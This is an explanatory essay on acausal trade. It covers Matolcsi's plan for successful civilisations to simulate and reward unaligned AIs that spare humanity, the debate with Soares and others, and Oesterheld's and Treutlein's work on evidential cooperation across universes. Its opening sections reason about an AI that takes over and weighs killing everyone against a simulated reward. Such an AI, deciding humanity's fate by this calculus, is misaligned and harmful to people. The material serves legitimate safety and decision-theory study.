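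A small request also helps with an AI whose goals have no limit. A real AI that spares the Earth still gets nearly all of the stars within reach, which *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* puts at 10²². It therefore only has to weigh what it could do in a simulation against the one planet it would gain by killing everyone. This answers the worry that such an AI might act as if it were certainly real, because it can gain an entire universe if it is real and very little if it is simulated.

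The AI may lose more than this by sparing the Earth, because turning it into a factory might be the fastest way to start colonising space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks the loss from a year's delay could be as much as one part in a hundred million. That would be a hundred trillion stars (own calculation), and an AI that wanted as many stars as possible would not give them up for a small chance of ten planets. The hosts would have to raise the reward to match. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their families that humanity could easily set aside one ten-millionth of its resources for the reward. If the AI lost a tenth of that share to the delay, and the hosts'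 universe were as large as the AI's, the threshold for q would again be one in eleven (own calculation).

An AI that only wants to survive has much less use for extra galaxies. Matolcsi hoped to ask such an AI to hand power to a successor that shared human values. The AI would be certain to survive if it agreed, would have a 50 per cent chance if it only spared the humans, and would have at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them. Commenters objected that an AI willing to give up so much for a promise would attract the same offer from many other simulators. Matolcsi accepted that this made the larger bargain less likely to work.

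### Why it amounts to a trade

Matolcsi thinks his proposal is basically acausal trade, although he finds it easier to think about in terms of simulations. Suppose humans keep control in a fraction w of worlds and AIs take over in the rest. Each successful civilisation runs N simulations, in all of which the AI cooperates and receives R. Averaged over all worlds, AIs then receive w × N × R and give up (1 − w) × c. If an AI considers itself equally likely to be in any of the positions it might occupy, then

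q = wN / (wN + 1 − w)

and the condition for sparing humanity becomes

w × N × R > (1 − w) × c

If w is 1 per cent, each successful civilisation runs a thousand simulations, and the reward and cost are the same as before, AIs receive 100 planets for every 0.99 they give up (own calculation).

For an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips, only the product of N and R matters, so a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Soares therefore thought that the argument depended only on the reward and not on the simulations. Matolcsi agreed about AIs that reason this way. But he thought the first AI to take over might reason less elegantly and care how likely it was to be simulated, and running more simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards.

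Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. The AI values ten planets ten times as much as one, but most humans care far more about whether the Earth survives than about whether their descendants own ten more planets among billions. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for someone who values every planet equally, as a total utilitarian might, because they would be giving up ten planets to save one.

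The promised reward is also due only after the people giving it are safe. Humans who have kept control of their AI don't need to reward anyone to save themselves, and refusing would not cause any harm in other worlds. Matolcsi feared that he would lose interest once his own friends were out of danger, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. Wei Dai replied that nothing we do today can bind people in that position, and compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of his money. Dai doubted that the same would be true of people in the future. People now benefit less and less from extra money, so a small fraction hardly matters to them, but it would matter much more to future utilitarians who could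 always turn more resources into more of what they valued.

An updateless civilisation would give the reward anyway. An evidential reasoner could also have a motive to do so if she had not yet learned how other worlds decided. Matolcsi later softened his promise. He agreed with a commenter that strong commitments were risky until people understood how to avoid acausal blackmail, and promised instead to remember how frightening the situation had been.

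The AI also has to know that the offer exists. Dr. Evil hears about his duplicate from people who never lie, but the AI would have to infer that its makers' more successful counterparts had a policy of rewarding it. Matolcsi wrote the post mainly to give the AI evidence of such a policy. *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay meant for an AI to read, also takes up Nelson's plan and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its kindness to humans.

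### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Soares raised the possibility that humans almost never keep control of AI. Giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control expresses uncertainty, and doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20 per cent of the branches into which our world will split. The facts that decide the outcome, such as how hard the problem is and how sensibly governments respond, may already be settled, so that nearly all branches end the same way. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, Soares estimated that the survivors could barely get the others a single star by trading away everything they had. There would be about 4 × 10²² failed branches for each successful one (own calculation), which is more than the 10²² stars in reach.

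Matolcsi replied that the reward could come from people whose branch split from ours 200 years ago rather than recently, or from beings that evolved elsewhere, provided they are similar enough to us for our plans to be evidence of theirs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also argued that a few quantum events matter more than Soares thought. Suppose an AI takeover would have been one ten-billionth more likely if Soares had never been born. A little quantum randomness a few decades ago could have prevented his birth, and so changed the odds of a takeover by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

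Soares accepted that 75 such events could very likely save a doomed world if they began fifty years before the takeover. His figure applied best to people who already saw the AI's factories approaching. But the further back the payers split off, the more strangers they have to rescue, and the less reason they have to care about us in particular. He also thought we would deserve little credit for a rescue. When Matolcsi suggested that our willingness to pay helps save us because it is correlated with other people's, Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong.

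Greenblatt proposed that the arrangement could work as insurance. Each civilisation would adopt a policy, before learning how competent it is, of helping the others if it succeeds. Even if most fail, the survivors might have plenty to share. In Soares's summary, each civilisation pledges a millionth of its resources, one in a thousand succeeds, and losses from distance and other causes reduce what is left by another factor of a thousand. A failed civilisation can then expect about a trillionth of a universe, or ten billion stars on the estimate above (own calculation).

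But insurance works badly when all the members suffer losses together, and Soares thought that civilisations about as capable as ours might nearly all fail together. He also doubted that the competent ones would join. He argued that by the time a civilisation understands this kind of bargain, it can see which others are hopeless, and nobody would share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Greenblatt answered that they might have signed up at the age of ten, before any of them had started smoking, which makes this the same dispute as the one over counterfactual mugging.

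### Whether an AI can tell that it is real

Successful humans also have to guess what the AIs in other worlds want. One AI might fill its universe with paperclips and another with golden obelisks. If there were a million equally common goals, a civilisation that divided ten million planets among them would give only ten to each. Matolcsi replied that each civilisation could pick a goal at random and reward an AI that had it. The paperclip AI would be rewarded in only a millionth of the worlds that humans control, but it would rule only a millionth of the worlds that AIs control, so it would still gain overall (own illustration).

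Soares then argued that most of the AIs humans simulated would never arise in reality. He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to invent an arrangement of particles that looks right today, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators might likewise produce a convincing AI and planet that match no real history. If singling out the real cases takes N extra bits of information, each gets only about 2⁻ᴺ of the payment. With N at 20, a payment of ten million planets would again shrink to about ten (own calculation). Soares thought an AI could use the same reasoning to become almost certain that it was real.

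Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. It may know the strength of gravity on its planet and how many eyes its makers have, but it can't tell whether these details are typical of real worlds or of simulated ones, so they are no evidence either way. Suppose that half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and that each of these runs two simulations of an AI that takes over. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so an AI that knew only this should think it two-thirds likely that it is simulated. The simulated AI doesn't need to be a copy of the real one. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants corkscrews, and neither knows which of them is simulated, both have a reason to give up a planet.

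They agreed to bet $100 on a panel of judges' decision, but Soares conceded while they were still drafting the terms. He accepted that hosts could avoid the problem by observing real cases. They could hide until an alien civilisation in their region of space was about to build an unaligned AI, then watch what the AI did. He also accepted that even when the simulators guess badly, AIs that can't tell which position they are in should take the offer, because AIs as a whole end up controlling more.

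Soares then argued that the hosts didn't need to hide. They could openly offer an AI two stars in return for one star's worth of kindness to its makers, or buy stored copies of the makers. An AI that expected to meet such buyers would have a reason to keep copies. But the buyers would be aliens, and some might want humans for reasons we wouldn't like, so Soares expected a strange future rather than a pleasant one. Matolcsi still wanted humans to run their own simulations, because otherwise an AI that found no aliens within reach could decide it had nothing to gain.

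After taking over, an unaligned AI could also simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored the humans, so that its earlier self would have had less reason to spare anyone. This is Elga's race between brains in vats, except that each side must also reward the simulated AIs. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually offer more than the AI, because many of them would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas the AI would value the Earth no more than any other planet.

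### Better uses for the money

Soares suggested that successful civilisations wanting to help people killed by an AI could create copies of them in their own universe instead of rewarding an AI elsewhere for sparing them. A patternist might regard this as a rescue. But Matolcsi wants people to keep living and raising children on Earth, which copies elsewhere wouldn't achieve. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* similarly points out that someone who measures survival by the number of living copies could get more of them by copying the survivors than by trading with a paperclip maximiser.

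Soares also thought that one large universe might be worth more than twice as much as two small ones, in which case humans would be wrong to split their resources even if no resources were lost in the trade. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will kill people's children. He argued that anyone who would not give up a billionth of humanity's future wealth to prevent those deaths should admit that their main concern is filling the universe with value.

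Another commenter accepted that the trade might work but denied that it should change anyone's priorities. Humans can give the reward only in worlds where they keep control, so the trade can move resources between worlds but can't create more. The more often humans keep control, the more they have to trade with. Matolcsi largely agreed, and he never offered the plan as a substitute for preventing a takeover. An AI in a hurry might still kill billions of people on the way to power, since a deduction from its ten-planet reward is trivial compared with the risk of losing the whole universe to a rival.

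### Which simulators to please

*Karma Tests* responds to Soares's worry that humans may almost never win. Its simulators would tamper with an AI's reasoning so that the AI was mistaken even about facts of logic, such as how hard it is to control an AI. No AI could then be sure that humans always lose, however strong its proof. According to the paper, the AI would still consider a human win only a remote possibility, but the hope is that this would be enough to make it spare a billionth of the universe.

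Commenting on the proposal in 2025, Matolcsi still mostly stood by his own post. He asked how an AI that couldn't trust its own logic would know whom to please. Its simulators might want it to be kind to humans, or they might be crystal people who cared about rocks. The reply was that an AI with 10²² stars would have enough to be kind to every weaker agent. Matolcsi answered that there might not be room for everyone if "agents" included beings that didn't yet exist.

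Matolcsi would begin with worlds that split from ours when ChatGPT came out, because the AIs and humans who win in those worlds could guess fairly well what the others want. Once they agreed, they could look for partners further back in history, and eventually in worlds with different physics or logic, although he thought trade with the last of these might not work at all. In his original post, he grants that even for nearby worlds, there could be so many possible simulators with different wishes that an AI would give up guessing and do what it originally wanted.

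## Cooperation across universes without any simulation

In most of the proposals so far, one party runs simulations to reward another, check on it, or leave it unsure where it is. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes cooperation without simulations. It argues that giving weight to the values of distant agents who reason as you do is evidence that they give weight to yours. The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

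By "multiverse" he means anything large enough to hold many agents who can't reach one another, including a single infinite space, so your partners may live under the same laws of physics as you. None of them has to simulate you, so it doesn't matter whether the universes that could run such a simulation have too little measure.

### From a donation game to other universes

Oesterheld starts with a variant of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people each send in C or D. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all send C and $5 if they all send D. D is the dominant strategy, but the organiser has picked players who think alike about strange problems like this, so a superrational player sends C.

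He then measures the payoffs by the players' values instead of their bank accounts. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little is left. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. In another universe, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of it, but also with wars, lonely people and suffering animals. She could reduce this suffering at little cost to her own aims. If the two agents reason alike and each helps the other's cause, both gain much more than they give up.

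Neither of them ever sees the benefit. The suffering reducer gains because there is less suffering somewhere she can't visit, so she has to care about what happens there. Someone who wants only a long and happy life for herself, the kind of person Life's Pact was meant to appeal to, has no reason to take part, because nobody in another universe can extend her life. At most, a distant agent could create a copy of her, which would matter to her only if she counted the copy's life as her own or valued it for some other reason.

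### The example calculation

Suppose the decisions of n agents are perfectly correlated and their goals are unrelated, so that helping one is neutral on average for the rest. Each can produce b_u units of value for her own goals, or b_other units for each of k members of the group chosen at random. If you help yourself, everyone does, and you get b_u. If you help others, everyone does, and each of the n agents has a k/n chance of choosing you. You can then expect

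n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other

So you should help others if k × b_other is greater than b_u. In the suffering example, k is 1 and you compare 100 with 1. In the donation game, k is 19, b_other is $2 and b_u is $5, so you compare $38 with $5 (own calculation).

The size of the group cancels out, and your own goals get no priority over anyone else's. A causal reasoner counts only the b_u she would lose. She might commit today to cooperate with copies of her that somebody will make tomorrow, since her commitment would cause theirs, but her commitment can't cause anything in distant universes that already exist.

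Real agents' decisions would not match perfectly. Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for weak correlations. Even if 99.99 per cent of them don't correlate with you at all, a billion others might remain. If your cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point, you can expect 10 million extra cooperators. A large number of extra cooperators is very likely if the billion agents decide mostly independently of one another, whereas in Pascal's wager a huge reward makes up for a tiny chance of getting it.

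Cooperators help by promoting values, which many agents can share, so non-cooperators can benefit without taking anything away from cooperators. For example, art created for the cooperators who love it also pleases art lovers who never cooperate. Help is wasted only if it serves values that few cooperators hold. If cooperators instead gave gifts to randomly chosen agents, and only one in 10,000 was a cooperator, the gifts would have to be worth 10,000 times as much to be worthwhile as they would if every recipient cooperated (own calculation).

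### Why nobody has to repay or check

Suppose one civilisation can help only a second, the second can help only a third, and the third can help only the first. No two of them can trade, but if they reason alike, each has a reason to help the next. Oesterheld concludes that you should help cooperators who can do nothing for you, because your choice may also be evidence about agents who can help you but whom you can't help.

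Cheating brings no advantage either, as long as the correlation holds. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate "unless your name is Dennis". A player called Dana has the same reasons to make an exception for herself, so if Dennis exempts himself, he should expect everyone else to do the same.

Learning what the other players will do can even remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells each player what the others will send. You learn that eighteen will defect and one will cooperate. Your choice now gives you almost no evidence about theirs, so you switch from cooperating to defecting, and so does nearly everyone else. You would also switch if the postal worker told you that all the others were cooperating. In a joint simulation, by contrast, players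 cooperate because they see what the others do and can respond.

Updateless players would keep cooperating no matter what the postal worker told them. For everyone else, evidential cooperation works best when each player knows what the others want but not what they have decided.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, formalizes the idea as a game. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of their values and available options. Players know only their own type. A player of type t assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other player being of type t′. The model assumes that each player's utility is a sum of contributions from all the universes. This assumption fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness across the multiverse.

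With enough players, what you produce in your own universe makes up a negligible part of your total. Nearly everything depends on what other players do, including those who share your values. If you compromise, so do they, and they do less for the goals you have in common. A compromise therefore benefits type t when

Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from a player of type t′) ≥ p(t | t) × (loss from a player of type t)

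where the sum covers all the other types. Suppose each player with different values would give you 3 units, and each player who shares your values would produce 1 unit less for them. If you think 40 per cent of the others have different values, you expect to gain 1.2 and lose 0.6. If you think only 20 per cent do, you expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.8, so you should refuse (own illustration).

The gains can shrink quickly as players become less confident that other types exist. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources, and the value of spending on either type's goals rises with the square root of the amount spent. The table gives the best equal bargain (own calculation).

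| Belief that another player is of the other type | Share of resources each gives to the other type's goals | Gain over no bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

This is the double decrease that Armstrong described for trade networks. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the amount spent, the gains fall more slowly.

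Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to describe when cooperation is stable. It is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each player's choice is best given what it indicates about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies if both players are almost sure that both will cooperate, and each thinks their own defection would indicate that the other had defected too. A Nash equilibrium instead treats the two choices as independent.

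Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves some players better off than in a Nash equilibrium and none worse off. Very unequal bargains therefore qualify, as they did in the joint simulation. Mutual defection also qualifies, since players who think their choices are independent have no reason to cooperate. The theorem shows that some consistent set of beliefs would support cooperation, but not that anyone should hold those beliefs.

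*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that every dependency equilibrium can be recast as another kind of equilibrium, in which a "correlation device" coordinates the players. Separate universes can't share such a device, but a common line of reasoning might serve the same purpose.

The players still have to choose one of the many possible bargains. Oesterheld suggests they should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein agrees that they must do so to avoid wasting possible gains, but warns that some ways of choosing the weights would leave certain players worse off than if they had refused the bargain. He thinks players might instead converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains.

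In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gains 1 for every unit either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns within each universe, so he gains the square root of twice the amount spent on them there. If each ignores the other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, they each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8 (own calculation). Both gain because the first unit spent on Bob's goals in Alice's universe is worth much more to him than the fifth unit spent on them in his own.

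With more than two players, some might do better by bargaining separately among themselves, and Treutlein shows that the Nash solution doesn't always prevent this. He also points out that you can't settle your beliefs first and then choose, because working out what your choice indicates about another agent requires working out how that agent reasons about you. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this difficulty was connected to his doubts that the idea had practical implications for humans.

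### How far the correlation reaches

One objection is that your decision may be evidence only about near copies of yourself, who would mostly share your values already, so cooperating with them would achieve little. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory can be combined with almost any values. Two agents may both follow EDT while one wants less suffering and the other wants more art. That makes it plausible that some strangers reason as you do, but it doesn't show that their decisions match yours as closely as the decisions of agents who share your goals.

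DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents may well correlate much more closely with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a key reason to doubt that humans and early AIs should act on evidential cooperation, and thinks it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

The difference between how strongly your cooperation is correlated with that of like-minded agents and with that of strangers matters even if strangers vastly outnumber like-minded agents. Suppose there are 100 equally common value systems, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit for her own values to create 3 units spread evenly over all 100. You gain if your cooperation is equally strong evidence that agents of every value system cooperate. You break even if the evidence is about a third as strong for strangers as for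 agents who share your values. If it were a tenth as strong, cooperators would have to create at least nine units for each one they gave up (own calculation). Weakening every correlation by the same factor doesn't change these results, so the large number of agents answers the worry about weak correlations but not DiGiovanni's objection.

Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what you do, so your cooperation would be evidence that they defect. Oesterheld doubts this is common. Suppose you think one agent in a thousand cooperates, and then learn that a randomly chosen agent cooperates. You would probably raise your estimate a little. If agents typically did the opposite of one another, you would have to lower it. He adds that evolution is unlikely to produce many minds that work out what others like them would do and then do the opposite.

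There is also a mathematical limit on negative links between agents' choices. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld measures the link between two agents' choices by their covariance, which here lies between −1/4 and 1/4. In a group of n agents, the average agent's covariances with all the others can't add up to less than −1/4, but they can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4, which is about 250,000 for a million agents (own calculation). For the average agent, positive links can therefore matter far more than negative ones. The argument doesn't rule out strong negative links with a particular group, and Oesterheld grants that its force depends on how likely you think the different patterns of links are.

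Even a willing cooperator might not know what distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide weak evidence of their values, since evolution probably shaped many of these agents too. He also recommends actions that would suit many value systems, such as encouraging moral reflection and cooperation, and ensuring that our better-informed descendants take up the idea. These actions would help only modestly, and agents with very unusual values might gain little. Simulating other civilisations could show more precisely what they want, though it might also reveal what they had decided, as the postal worker did.

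### Proofs in place of simulations

Agents who want firmer grounds for cooperation than similarity may not need simulations. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch favours proofs, which he thinks take less computation because they can refer to themselves without starting an endless chain of simulations.

He recommends a result called Payor's lemma. To apply it, let x be the statement that both parties keep an agreement, and let S be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Each party's rule is to keep the agreement if it can prove S.

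1. Suppose x is provable. S follows from x, so S is provable too.
2. By their rule, both parties then keep the agreement, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if x is provable, it is true. They are therefore a proof of S, and both parties keep the agreement.

Neither party has to simulate the other, but each has to know that the other follows the rule. A commenter on Critch's post argued that simulation supplies this knowledge, so even very different agents could see what the other was doing and respond. Without simulation, the commenter argued, you can cooperate only with agents whose decisions you can already connect to yours by reasoning. However, simulating a partner accurately also requires knowing a great deal about it.

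Critch would avoid much of this difficulty by not dealing with particular partners. He suggests working out which norms almost any civilisation would endorse if it thought about what civilisations ought to endorse. He regards moral philosophy as a rough attempt to do this. He expects many of the norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. People should get your consent before entering your home, and aliens should get ours before visiting the Earth. A civilisation in another universe should likewise get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

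These norms are simple enough that many civilisations might find them independently, which makes them better candidates for agreement than the detailed requirements of Life's Pact. They also require much less. A civilisation can respect boundaries without rewarding anyone, so most of the gains in Oesterheld's examples would still depend on knowing what others value. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey the norms automatically, and he says the norms won't solve AI safety.

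### A trade with a universe under different laws

Trade between universes with different physical laws raises the question of what either side could provide that the other couldn't make for itself. One answer, from an online discussion, involves an embassy. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a fifth of the multiverse consists of 100 deterministic universes. Life would evolve in each, a planet-sized computer could simulate their early history, and their laws would allow a hypercomputer, meaning a machine that can complete infinitely many steps.

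In one of these universes, a species loves diplomatic ritual and wants other universes to host an ambassador of its kind. Meanwhile, a fifth of your utility depends on how much of the multiverse contains infinitely many happy humans. You simulate the species' early history, prove how it will use its hypercomputer, and build the embassy. The species can use the hypercomputer to see what every universe does, so it finds your embassy and creates the happy humans in return. As a share of everything you care about, your expected gain is

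0.2 × 0.2 × 1/100 × 0.2 = 0.00008

or 0.008 per cent. The trade is worthwhile if the simulation and the embassy together take up less than that.

The example shows that such a trade is possible. You can't create infinitely many humans, and the species can't put an ambassador in your universe. But the trade depends on the species caring where its ambassadors are. If it only wanted as many as possible, it could create them itself and would need nothing from you.

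The argument fails as a reason to build an embassy because its figures are invented and nobody knows whether any universe contains a hypercomputer. It also depends on simulation, since you have to simulate the species to learn what it wants, and the species has to compute your universe to check whether you complied. Without either step, you would be building an embassy for a species you had only imagined, and another species might object to embassies just as strongly as this one wants them.

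A trade based on specialisation would need a simpler mechanism. Suppose you want happy lives and a distant agent wants crystals, and each of you cares about the total across all universes. With the same effort, your universe can produce one happy life or ten crystals, while the other can produce ten happy lives or one crystal. If you each produce what you want yourselves, the total is one happy life and one crystal. If you each produce what the other wants, the total is ten of each (own illustration). Correlated decisions would be enough to support this exchange, but you would first need some reason to think that agents in universes good at producing happy lives tend to want crystals.
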